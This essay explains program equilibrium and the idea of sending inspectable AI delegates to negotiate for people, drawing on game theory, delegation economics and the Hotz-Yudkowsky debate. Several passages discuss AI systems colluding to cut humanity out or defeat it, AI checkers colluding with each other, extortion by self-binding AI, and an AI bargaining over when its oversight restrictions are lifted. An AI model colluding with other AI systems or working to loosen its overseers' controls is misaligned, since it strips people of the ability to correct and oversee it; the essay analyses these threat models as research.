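# Inspectable AI delegates negotiating for people whose own minds cannot be inspected

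## Cooperation between programs that can read each other, and why people are left out

An inspectable delegate is an AI system that negotiates and decides for a person (the principal) and whose decision procedure the other party (the counterpart) can examine before acting. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists have known since the 1980s that programs able to read each other's code can reach agreements that ordinary players cannot, because each program can make its cooperation depend on what it reads in the other. People have no code to show, and whether a delegate could make up for that depends on how reading each other's code helps programs cooperate.

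### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players, here called Ada and Ben, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives Ada's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
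| **Ada defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ada gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Ben defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives her more in both cases, so it dominates cooperating. Ben's position is the same, so both defect and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player needs to know only their own payoffs, and the argument works with any other numbers in the same order.

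Talking first does not help by itself, because a promise to cooperate does not change the payoffs. Taking turns does not help either. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, because whoever received help first would have no reason to return it, and both lose their harvests.

A conditional promise ("I will cooperate if you will") looks more useful, but it is hard to define when the players move at the same time. If Ada commits to matching Ben's move and Ben commits to doing the opposite of Ada's, no pair of moves satisfies them both. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) gives a commercial example. Two shops each advertise televisions at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, and no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements.

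### Programs that read programs

The difficulty goes away if each side's promise depends on the other side's instructions rather than its move. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a computer program that receives the text of the other player's program as input and outputs a move. This works because, as John von Neumann observed in the 1940s, a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. The submitted programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by submitting a different one.

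Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had found the same program in the 1980s. If Ada and Ben both submit it, the texts match and each gets 3.

If Ada submits any other program, its text differs from Ben's, so his program defects. She then gets 0 if her program cooperates and 1 if it defects. A cleverer program can't do better, because Ben's program checks only whether the texts match, not what hers would do. The most she can get is 1, less than the 3 she would have got by matching Ben's program, so she has no reason to deviate. The argument for defecting in the original game assumed that Ada's choice could not affect Ben's move, but here submitting a different program makes his program defect.

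If Ben types one extra space in his copy, the texts differ and both programs defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) calls the arrangement brittle because two strangers would have to write exactly the same text to cooperate.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) analyse a sturdier design in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. Source code is precise enough to prove theorems about what it will do. Their program, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches every possible proof up to some fixed length for one showing that the counterpart will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. Provided the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that is going to defect, so nobody can exploit it. A player facing it can get 0, 1 or 3, but never 5.

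Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough. This is not obvious, because each needs a proof about the other, whose behaviour depends on a proof about the first. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both would defect. The programs cooperate because of a bounded version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a formal system can show that a proof of some statement would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement outright. Two DUPOCs meet that condition by construction, because a short proof that they cooperate would cause them to cooperate. So the proof exists, and both programs find it. Since neither can earn more than 3 against the other, the pair is also a program equilibrium.

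Another program cooperates unless it can prove that its counterpart will defect. By the same theorem, two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it seems the friendlier of the two designs.

DUPOC looks at what the other program will do, so that program's text can be quite different and even in another programming language. Critch and colleagues show that DUPOC cooperates, for example, with a program that looks for a proof of a weaker claim, that its own cooperation would imply its counterpart's. Roughly, DUPOC cooperates with any program that reliably cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. Going through proofs in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with their length, but a program that tries the known proof first would finish almost at once. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion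 in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since written the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) examines a third route, simulation. One such program cooperates outright 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates how the counterpart's program would play against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, on average after about twenty levels, and every level above then copies that cooperation. A counterpart that always defects against such a program gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, well short of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

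### Good and bad equilibria

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one case of a general result. In any game, each player has a floor, the lowest payoff the other players can force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the floor is 1, because a player who defects gets at least 1 and a counterpart who defects can keep them from getting more. Tennenholtz proved that if a combination of strategies gives every player at least their floor, some program equilibrium has the same payoffs. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games. The proof extends the copy-comparing program. Each player submits a program whose text lists the agreed strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. If all the texts match, each program plays its part of the agreement. If one differs, the other programs punish the player who submitted it by holding their payoff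 to the floor.

The theorem allows bad agreements as well as good ones. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues note. Some lopsided deals are equilibria too. Suppose the agreed text has Ada always cooperate and Ben cooperate half the time, decided by a coin toss. Ada averages 1.5 and Ben averages 4. Ada may resent this, but she has no reason to deviate because any other program would leave her with at most 1. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to bind themselves could also use that ability for extortion and brinkmanship.

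Kalai and colleagues proved a version for two-person games in which the players can also decide by joint lottery. Either player may decline to commit and play the original game, so the result does not depend on forcing anyone to take part. It also leaves open which equilibrium the players will reach. Duclaux and colleagues provide a little evidence on that from Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in which they varied how much each program could learn about the other. More information raised both the amount of cooperation that equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when higher-scoring programs multiplied at the expense of the rest. They were worried about collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another, so in their setting more cooperation was undesirable.

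### What a person lacks

If Ada herself plays against one of these programs, with no program of her own, it defects, however dependable a cooperator she is. The copy-comparing program finds no matching text, and DUPOC has no code from which to prove that she will cooperate. She gets 1 if she defects and 0 if she cooperates. Critch and colleagues remark that DUPOC likewise does not cooperate with badly written software whose "spaghetti code" is too tangled for it to analyse.

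An agent is illegible when others cannot read or check its decision procedure well enough to rely on it. Ada is illegible for more than one reason, and removing one would not remove the rest.

A person has no readable code, and she cannot produce a record of the contents of her mind the way a computer can record its internal processes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on risks to human survival, lists this among the reasons people might be displaced from games that require trust, along with being slower and making worse decisions than software.

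Suppose Ada tries to get around this by writing down her rule that she will cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with her. A counterpart could reason about the rule, but Ada has no way to prove that she follows it, and a liar could write the same thing. Tennenholtz's game avoids this problem because the computer executes the same text that the counterpart reads.

Even if a perfect scan could reveal her intentions, she could still change her mind. Once she knows that the counterpart will cooperate, she gets 5 by defecting and 3 by keeping to her rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this doubt about whether transparent players would carry out a visible intention when they would gain by ignoring it. It suggests that such players do better if they can adopt protocols they cannot revoke. A submitted program is irrevocable as long as nobody can edit it after the inspection,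 but a person has no obvious way to make her own procedure irrevocable.

A second problem is that Ada would need to read the counterpart. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people cannot take part in coordination among superintelligent systems because they cannot reason reliably about those systems' code. He expects that twenty such systems with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. His argument is brief, concerns systems far beyond human ability, and assumes that they could read one another. Even without that assumption, someone who cannot follow a counterpart's code cannot make her cooperation depend on that code.

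*ARCHES* proposes one way to include people in this kind of cooperation: build a program that models the person and let the counterpart reason about the model. The resulting agreement would be about as trustworthy as the model's predictions of the person's behavior, and the counterpart would also have to be willing to rely on those predictions.

### Degrees of legibility, and older substitutes

Most real cases fall between complete transparency and none. People predict each other fairly well, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them "translucent". Firms and countries often have to deliberate in public, so they may be easier to see into than individuals. With software, someone may be able to question an AI model without seeing its internals, or may know only which family of models it belongs to.

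People also dealt with strangers long before anyone could read a program, mostly through reputation, law and collateral. These penalize defection, so they require much less insight into anyone's mind. Suppose Ada and Ben each lodge a deposit of 3 with a third party, who keeps the deposit of anyone who defects. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector brings 1 − 3 = −2, which is less than the 0 from cooperating. Cooperation therefore dominates, as it would with any deposit above 2. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests connecting AI agents to existing commitment devices, including this kind of escrow.

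Each substitute has drawbacks. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that contracts never specify everything and are expensive to enforce, while reputation needs accurate monitoring and patient players. The deposit needs a third party who can tell who defected and whom both sides trust with the money. People whose minds cannot be inspected can still sometimes cooperate with programs, but they are at a disadvantage where courts are slow or absent, where the parties will not meet again, or where the stakes are larger than any deposit they could post. In those situations, AI agents that can condition their actions on each other's source code would have what *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes as possibilities for commitment unavailable to humans.

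AI systems may not have that ability. The programs in the theorems are a few lines long, while a large neural network is an enormous array of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and having all the numbers is not enough to tell what the network will do. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an older essay, argues that systems trained in this way could be as opaque to one another as human brains are. Its example is the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped the connections between them, but years of work have still not explained most of how they function. The essay allows that later systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read, because they would benefit from being trusted, but even then an inspection could miss something the system had arranged in its surroundings beforehand. Language models can read short programs and respond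 to them, but that is far easier than reading each other's weights. So the AI system negotiating with Ada may be no easier to read than she is, and one that she sent in her place would be readable only if somebody had built it that way.

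## The proposal: send a readable representative

The idea of sending a readable program in a person's place came out of an argument about superintelligent AI. On 15 August 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated George Hotz, a programmer and well-known hacker who writes online as geohot. Yudkowsky thought two superintelligent systems could both cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Hotz disagreed. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), posted the next day, Hotz wrote that he was 99% sure this was impossible for complex systems with limited time. He expected AI systems to remain inscrutable arrays of numbers, and he could not see how any practical system would prove theorems about another. He added that the last thing he would do in a negotiation is give the other side his source code.

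On the online forum LessWrong, a commenter discussing the debate answered that the players never need to show each other their own code. Each can submit a program written to negotiate for them, and these programs can reason about each other. Only the negotiating programs have to be readable. The commenter wrote that "even humans" can therefore take part, and that they might do better this way than by negotiating contracts in person. A comment under *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate*, a post on the same forum, extends the idea to company bylaws, which are also readable rules that act for people whose minds can't be read.

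The argument applies to AI systems as well as to people. A large neural network that nobody can interpret could also send a small, readable program to negotiate for it, so Hotz's point about inscrutable systems is not conclusive by itself.

### The arena

The commenter imagined the negotiation taking place in an arena, a closed computing environment that runs the negotiators and reveals only the result. Suppose Ada is selling Ben a used car. She would accept any price above $6,000, and he would pay up to $8,000. Each puts their limit in a delegate's instructions and submits the delegate to the arena. There the delegates read each other's code and instructions and agree on the midpoint, $7,000. The arena outputs the price, and neither Ada nor Ben sees the other's delegate.

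Most of this was already in the theory. As Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in the field, explains in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Tennenholtz's programs run on a shared computer and read each other's code there, so Ada does not have to understand Ben's code herself. The arena adds secrecy, which is meant to address Hotz's worry about giving away his source code.

The secrecy is incomplete because a verdict can reveal some of the information behind it. If Ben knows that the delegates split the difference, he can work out from a price $1,000 below his own limit that Ada's limit was $1,000 below the price. This hardly matters for one car, but it would matter if they expected to bargain again.

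### The joint construction service

Wei Dai described another design in a separate online discussion. It began as a story about two AI systems that exchange proposals until they agree on a joint way of making decisions. They then build a new AI that follows it, each watching to make sure that the other doesn't tamper with the construction. Finally they transfer everything they control to the new AI and shut themselves down. Another participant asked for a version simple enough to program, and Dai turned the story into a game with these rules:

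- Each player sends a text to a construction service.
- The service builds one machine for each distinct text and runs the text as that machine's program. Players who send the same text share a machine.
- Each player chooses whether to transfer their resources to the machine. If they do, the machine makes all their moves.
- The machines, and any players who kept their resources, then play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

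Suppose Ada and Ben both send a program that cooperates if everyone has transferred their resources to it and defects otherwise. If both transfer, the machine cooperates for both, and each gets 3. If Ada keeps her resources, the machine holds only Ben's and defects for him, so she gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. If she sends a different text, the service builds two machines, and Ben's machine defects because it has only his resources. So as long as Ben sends the agreed program and transfers, Ada does best to do the same. There is also a bad equilibrium in which both keep their resources and defect, because a player who transfers alone still faces a defector and can get no more than 1.

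The participant who had asked for the model wanted one that did not rely on matching texts. This one still does, but the players can talk beforehand and copy out whatever they agree on, so they don't have to arrive at the same text independently, as two strangers would.

This design suits people because the program checks only whether Ada has handed over her resources, so nobody has to read her mind or predict what she will do. In the arena she must carry out the verdict herself, but here the machine already holds her money and can pay Ben without her. This works only for things she can hand over, such as a bank balance. If the deal requires her to work for Ben or keep his secret, no machine can do that for her. And while the AI systems in Dai's story shut themselves down after the transfer, Ada will still be there and may want her resources back.

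### Human promises written as programs

Two LessWrong essays from 2026 start from the human side. The first, *Precommitments*, argues that people can never commit themselves absolutely. They can use vows or contracts to attach penalties to changing their minds, but they can always accept the penalty later and do something else. The essay also explains why anyone would want to give up that freedom, citing the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that the right to be sued is a power to make promises, because few people would lend money to someone they couldn't sue.

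The essay that follows it proposes that people encode their promises to AI systems in programs, which an AI can inspect instead of taking their word. In one scenario, which the author used the AI model Claude to illustrate, an AI system has limited network access and needs human approval for every action. Its operators have told it that these restrictions are temporary, but they change jobs every couple of years, and their replacements have no particular reason to honour an informal promise they didn't make. The AI therefore asks for a program it can read line by line, which sets out the conditions for lifting each restriction and raises a public alert if those conditions are met but the restriction stays in place.

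This program does much less than the delegates in the arena. It does not negotiate, so people have to settle the terms before anyone writes it, and it does not lift the restrictions itself. The operators could ignore its alert, though doing so would embarrass them. But a short program with fixed rules is much easier to read than an AI system that bargains.

Inspection does not remove the need for trust, which the essay illustrates with a child who promises not to play a video game during exam week. The family locks the game and console in a safe with a timer. A parent can test the lock, but the child could still play at a friend's house. The parent no longer has to trust the child's willpower, but must trust the safe and trust that opening it is the only way to play. Similarly, an AI that reads the operators' program still has to trust that they are running it and that a public alert would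 embarrass them.

People could instead vouch for the promise. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Cleo Nardo (2025) suggested that an AI could name people it trusts to keep a promise no court would enforce, and offered a list of 16 prominent AI researchers. Nobody then has to turn the promise into code, but the AI has to rely on a small group of people whose minds are no easier to read than Ada's.

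### Four premises

The case for sending a delegate rests on four premises:

1. The counterpart, or a checker it trusts, can read the delegate well enough to know how it will decide.
2. The delegate's decision binds the person, because she either cannot undo it or would lose too much by doing so.
3. The delegate decides roughly as the person would want.
4. The counterpart can check, before it commits itself, that the delegate is readable and binding.

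If all four conditions hold, the counterpart can deal with Ada as it would with a program, and the theorems about program equilibrium extend to her.

Each of these requirements prevents a different failure. If Ada's delegate is too complex to analyse, the proof-searching program DUPOC defects against it just as it would against Ada. If the delegate is readable but Ada makes the move herself, Ben can prove that the delegate chose to cooperate and still get 0, because Ada gets 5 by defecting. A delegate that misunderstands Ada can commit her to a deal she never wanted. And if Ben cannot tell a binding delegate from a decoy, he has to treat an honest Ada the same as a dishonest one.

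Ben does not need to check that the delegate is faithful to Ada. In the Prisoner's Dilemma he cares about what her side will do, and a binding delegate's choice stands even if it has misread her wishes. Fidelity matters mainly to Ada, but it affects Ben indirectly because she has more reason to look for a way out if her delegate makes a bad deal.

The premises are also hard to satisfy together. A few lines of code are easy to read but can't capture much of what a person wants, and a system that captures her wishes well is likely to be large and hard to read. The more firmly a delegate binds her, the more its mistakes harm her.

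### How a delegate differs from an adviser, a mediator, a merged agent and a copy

An adviser, human or artificial, recommends a decision but leaves Ada to make it. Ben gains little by inspecting the adviser, because Ada can ignore the advice. An AI system that drafts her offers and waits for her approval is an adviser, even if it does most of the talking.

A delegate works for one player within the rules, while a mediator belongs to neither side. Economists use "mediator" for someone or something that changes the rules of the game so that self-interested players reach a better result, for instance by arranging payments between them or recommending a move to each. The arena is somewhat like a mediator, since it serves both players, but it makes no proposals.

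AI systems might also merge. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, another LessWrong post, considers systems that become a single agent by combining their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that guide their choices. After a merger, only one party remains, so there is no more bargaining. Dai's construction service comes close to this, because one machine ends up with both players' resources. Two delegates, by contrast, still represent two people who want different things, and neither person needs a utility function that anyone could write down. The post adds that an AI whose operators can shut it down or alter it probably could not merge with one whose operators can't. Ada's delegate would face a similar difficulty if she could switch it off or rewrite it halfway through, because Ben couldn't rely on it to keep the deal.

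A copy of Ada's mind, if anyone could make one, ought to be very faithful to her, at least at first. But it would be as hard to interpret as her brain, even if Ben had every number in the file. It would also be as tempted as she is to defect once it knew that Ben was going to cooperate.

*ARCHES* proposed a model of a person that only predicts what Ada will do, and she still acts for herself. A binding delegate makes the decision for her, so Ben doesn't have to predict what she will decide.

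### Objections from the thread

A persistent critic of the commenter's arena proposal asked what would make anyone obey the verdict. In the scenario Hotz and Yudkowsky had debated, superintelligent systems were dividing the universe, with no neutral party to enforce a deal and no hardware they could all trust. The critic imagined ten such systems agreeing to defeat humanity and share what they won. Nine of them would then turn on the one whose goals were least like theirs, promise never to betray each other, and betray another member of the group.

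The commenter replied that this was a separate question. The commenter was assuming that the parties expect each other to follow the verdict, and arguing that secrecy, lying and unreadable players are then no longer obstacles. If nobody would follow the verdict, there would be no point in discussing how to reach one. The commenter also suggested that more intelligent agents would be better at working out which verdicts others would respect, and that they would have reason to share the information that makes agreement possible, since conflict wastes everyone's resources.

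The reply seems right as a defence of the logic. But it still assumes the second premise, that the decision binds the person, and the speculation about very intelligent agents does little to support it. How serious this is depends on who is bargaining. Superintelligent systems with no court above them would have to work out from scratch how to bind themselves. Ada and Ben can sign a contract, or leave the money and the car keys with a third party until the delegates have finished.

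The critic also said a player could cheat by sending a negotiator that has no information about the player's real goals, designing it to extract the largest possible concessions, and breaking the agreement later. Inspecting the negotiator would not expose the plan, because the negotiator would contain no information about it.

If the delegate's decision is binding, the later betrayal fails. Even if Ada plans to defect, Ben gets his 3 if her delegate cooperates, because she can't undo that decision. The concessions are harder to prevent. In the car sale, Ada could tell her delegate that her minimum is $7,000 when it is really $6,000. Splitting the difference then gives a price of $7,500, so Ben pays $500 more than if she had been truthful, even though her delegate hid nothing from Ben's delegate. Ben can also lie about his limit. If she claims a limit of $7,600 and he claims $7,400, the delegates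 find no price that suits both and the sale falls through, although a price of $7,000 would have left each of them $1,000 better off.

The commenter thought players would have good reason to send negotiators that are easy to reason about and faithfully pursue their objectives. The commenter saw an incentive to lie as the same conflict one level up, which the parties could also negotiate away. The car sale suggests that this is only partly true. Ada and Ben would both gain from an agreement to give truthful instructions if the alternative is no sale. But to enforce it, each would need to know what the other really wants, and neither can inspect the other's mind. Ben can read the delegate's instructions, but he can't tell from them whether they match what Ada really wants.

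Ben also needs to know that the code he was shown is the code that is running. The critic thought special hardware could settle this where it exists. A comment under *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate* raised the related problem of "trusting trust", where the tools that turn source code into a working program insert something harmful, so even honest-looking code may not be safe.

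### What a place at the table is worth

If all four premises hold, sending a delegate gets Ada 3 instead of 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Ben. But she and Ben need each other equally in that game. Against a much stronger party, she might gain very little.

Tennenholtz's folk theorem guarantees Ada only her floor, the amount she could secure alone with everyone else working against her. Suppose a company run by AI systems can earn 90 by itself, Ada can earn 1 by herself, and together they can earn 100. Working together brings in an extra 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. If their delegates can agree on any division of the 100, every division that gives the company at least 90 and Ada at least 1 is a possible equilibrium. Ada could end up with as much as 10 or as little as 1, which is no more than she can earn by herself.

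Her prospects get worse as the company needs her less. If it can earn 98 alone, she can get at most 2. At 99, there is no extra money to share.

She could even end up worse off than if the company had left her alone. If the company can wreck her business, her floor is whatever she would have left afterward, perhaps 0. A program could commit the company to carrying out a threat to wreck it, even if doing so would also hurt the company. Some of the possible equilibria then leave her with less than the 1 she was earning before anyone offered to negotiate.

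Hotz hoped that if superintelligent systems fail to coordinate, people could play them off against each other. A commenter under *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate* thought the systems were far more likely to play people off against their rivals. Another online commenter compared people to orangutans, which have abilities that humans lack but have gained little from human society. The same commenter pointed out that people make systematic mistakes, so they can agree to trades that are bad for them. A delegate that reliably turned down such trades would need to identify what is good for a person even when she doesn't, which is much of what makes AI alignment difficult.

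The stronger parties also might not want an arena. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots, much as retired people live in a foreign country, if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect people's property. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* replies that AI systems able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves. They would not need an arena for negotiating with each other either, so Ada might have nowhere to send her delegate unless they built one for her benefit.

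People are in a better position while they still control things that an AI system wants and cannot take. Nardo considers this situation, in which AI systems have different goals from their developers but are not powerful enough to take over. Such a system would promise to be safe and useful for a fixed period, such as 2026 to 2028, in return for payment afterwards. Before paying, people would check that it had kept its promise and that it would spend the money acceptably. Because the AI would have to do its part first and trust people to pay, a human promise that it could inspect might be worth a lot to both sides.

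## Whether binding the delegate binds the person

A delegate's decision is useful to Ben only if it binds Ada. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s as strategic delegation, which means appointing an agent partly for the effect on the other side. The agents they study are managers, lawyers and diplomats, but most of the reasoning applies to AI delegates too. Whether strategic delegation works depends mainly on what the other side can see and what the principal can secretly change.

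### Appointing an agent as a commitment

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer announces a limit of $16,000, the seller won't believe it, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more rather than lose the house. But if the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 and no more, and the board can't meet again for months, the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

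A principal can get this effect by giving an agent instructions that are hard to change, as the board did, or by appointing an agent with different interests. Schelling's example of the second is car insurance. A motorist's threat to sue isn't very believable, but an insurance company has more reason to go through with a lawsuit because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Either way, the other side has to see the commitment, or the principal gives up flexibility without gaining anything.

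An inspectable delegate with locked instructions is much like the agent with the absent board. But the lock works equally well for generous and greedy instructions. Ada can use it to promise cooperation or to refuse any price for her car below the one she names.

### Contracts that everyone can see

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, studied games in which each player hires an agent under a contract that everyone knows, and the agents then play. They proved that any Pareto optimal outcome (one in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse) can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Such an equilibrium doesn't rely on threats or promises that a player would abandon when the time came.

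In Merzoni's (2008) *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, the agent's pay rises with the principal's payoff up to a target, the level that is best for the players jointly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ada and Ben could each pay their agent $1 for every point the principal gets, up to 3. If Ben's agent cooperates, Ada's agent earns $3 whether it cooperates and gets her 3 points or defects and gets her 5, so it has no reason to defect. If Ben's agent defects, Ada's agent earns $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating, so it also defects.

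Ben can't gain by paying his agent for all 5 points. That agent would always defect, Ada's agent would see this in the contract and defect too, and Ben would get 1 instead of 3. The visible contract serves the same purpose as readable source code in Tennenholtz's game. In this simplified version, mutual defection is also an equilibrium between the agents, though both earn less from it than from cooperating.

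Merzoni points out that target contracts pay the same for many different actions, so they fail if the agent has to make an effort that the principal can't observe. An AI delegate that needs no incentive to make an effort would avoid this problem. Katz (2006), in *Observable Contracts as Commitments*, solved it for human agents by letting the contracts depend on each other. Each agent then punishes the other side if that side's contract doesn't lead to the best joint result, much as a program that compares the other program's text with its own punishes any difference.

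Visible contracts also allow bad agreements. Polo and Tedeschi proved in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* that these contracts can support any outcome that gives each side at least its floor, including wasteful ones. So delegation, like program equilibrium, makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Contracts that the other side cannot see

If Ben can't see Ada's contract with her agent, changing it doesn't change what he does. Ada will therefore choose the instructions that are best for her given the move she expects from Ben, and her agent will make the same move she would have made herself. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved that under certain conditions hidden contracts leave a game's Nash outcomes unchanged. A Nash outcome is one in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. The Prisoner's Dilemma's only Nash outcome is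 mutual defection, so a hidden contract leaves Ada and Ben with 1 each.

Katz's result requires everyone to know that some contract solves the usual principal-agent problems, such as motivating the agent and sharing risk. The principal and agent must also have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought real cases would typically fail these conditions, and that clauses written to manage the agent could then commit the principal by accident. For example, a firm may have to pay its salesman a commission to keep him working. The commission makes him keener than the firm to close a sale, and customers can rely on that without reading his contract.

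An AI with no interests of its own comes close to meeting Katz's conditions. It has no preferences over income and effort, so it doesn't share Ada's, but it also has no reason to choose differently than she would. Because it needs no commission or protection from risk, Ada has no reason to write the kind of clause that would accidentally commit her, and Ben can't infer anything reassuring from her sending a delegate. If her instructions are hidden, Ben is no better off dealing with a perfectly obedient delegate than with Ada herself.

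Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, found that hidden delegation can still help, depending on how likely the other side is to observe it, whether the game might be repeated, and whether the principal gives the agent incentives or instructions. An AI that only follows orders is an agent under instructions. But a developer could train a model to refuse to break agreements, whatever its user asks. If Ben knows which model Ada is using, he could rely on that disposition without seeing her instructions, as he might rely on an insurance company's concern for its reputation.

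Even a fixed disposition may not bind Ada if she controls the facts it works from. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives an example from auctions. A bidder's best bid is half of what the item is worth to them, but a safety rule stops their automated bidder from offering more than 40% of the value they report. If the item is worth $100, an honest report leads to a bid of $40. Reporting $125 instead allows the bidder's best bid of $50, so the rule restricts the delegate but not the person.

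Dube proves a general version of this. A principal who misdescribes themselves to a delegate can gain at most the difference between the best result any description could get from it and the result an honest description gets. When Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers, honest reports left money unclaimed with every model, and exaggerated reports recovered it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, had already shown that users of learning agents in repeated games generally have an incentive to mislead their own agents.

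A rule such as "defect only if the other side is dishonest" therefore protects Ben only weakly if Ada supplies the evidence of dishonesty. The restriction has to make defection unavailable, whatever she tells the delegate. According to Dube's theorem, a restriction that changes what the delegate would do for an honest principal can't both keep honesty the best policy and leave the principal's best outcome within reach. The designer of a helpful assistant would regret losing that outcome, but here it is Ada defecting while Ben cooperates, which Ben needs to rule out.

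### Games played in turn

Hidden contracts can do more when the players move one after the other. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, use a bargaining game over $6. Ben offers Ada either $1 or $5 and keeps the rest if she accepts. If she refuses, both get nothing. Playing for herself, Ada accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, so Ben offers $1. There is another Nash equilibrium in which Ben offers $5 because Ada would refuse $1, but he has no reason to believe that she would really refuse.

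Now suppose Ada hires an agent. Ben can see that she has hired one but can't see the contract. A tough contract pays the agent only for refusing $1 or accepting $5, while a weak one pays for accepting either. If Ben thinks there is at least a four-in-five chance that the contract is tough, offering $1 earns him at most $1 on average, a fifth of the $5 he would keep if the agent accepted. Offering $5 also leaves him with $1, so he might as well do that.

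Koçkesen and Ok argue that Ben should expect a tough contract, because a weak one would gain Ada nothing and she would have had no reason to pay an agent. Under what they consider reasonable restrictions on Ben's beliefs, they show that Ada always delegates and gets the better deal, provided the agent costs her less than the $4 she gains. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (Koçkesen, 2007) extends the theory to games in which both sides can hire agents. In these games, hidden contracts can support any Nash outcome that gives both players more than their floors, which can leave both better off than if they had played for themselves.

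None of this makes cooperation possible in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Koçkesen's result lets the players reach Nash outcomes that they could not otherwise have made believable, but the only Nash outcome in this game is mutual defection. In the bargaining game, the agent never has to carry out the tough instruction, because Ben makes the generous offer. A delegate told to cooperate does have to carry out the instruction, and Ada would get 5 instead of 3 by secretly changing it. Letting Ben move first makes no difference, since her best hidden instruction after he cooperates is still to defect. Ben would cooperate in a single round only if he could see the instructions or had some other reason to trust them.

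### Renegotiation and side deals

Showing Ben the agent's instructions does not commit Ada if she can change them afterwards. Suppose Ben has read the agent's tough contract and offers $1 anyway. Ada and her agent can gain by cancelling the contract and accepting the dollar. Ben can foresee this, so the contract doesn't deter him from making the low offer. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, show that if the principal and agent can renegotiate at any point without difficulty, the principal can do no better by delegating than by acting alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ada would gain 2 by rewriting the instructions once Ben has committed to cooperating.

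Gerratana and Koçkesen found an exception when the principal can't see what the other side has done. In a smaller version of the bargaining game, Ben offers either $1 or $2 out of $3. The agent collects whatever Ben offers, and must pay Ada $2 after accepting an offer or 50 cents after refusing one. If Ben offers $1, the agent loses $1 by accepting and 50 cents by refusing, so it refuses. If he offers $2, the agent accepts and breaks even. After an offer of $1, the agent would like Ada to settle for a smaller payment. But she can't see the offer and suspects that Ben offered $2 and the agent wants to keep some of it, so she says no and the contract stands.

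An honest AI delegate would undo this protection. If it told Ada that Ben had offered only $1, she would believe it and change its instructions. An arena that hides everything until the verdict could prevent this, but only if it also stops the delegate from messaging Ada. Hiding the offer doesn't help in every game. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a similar game in which the original contract fails because the agent can propose a new payment that the principal would accept whatever the other side had done.

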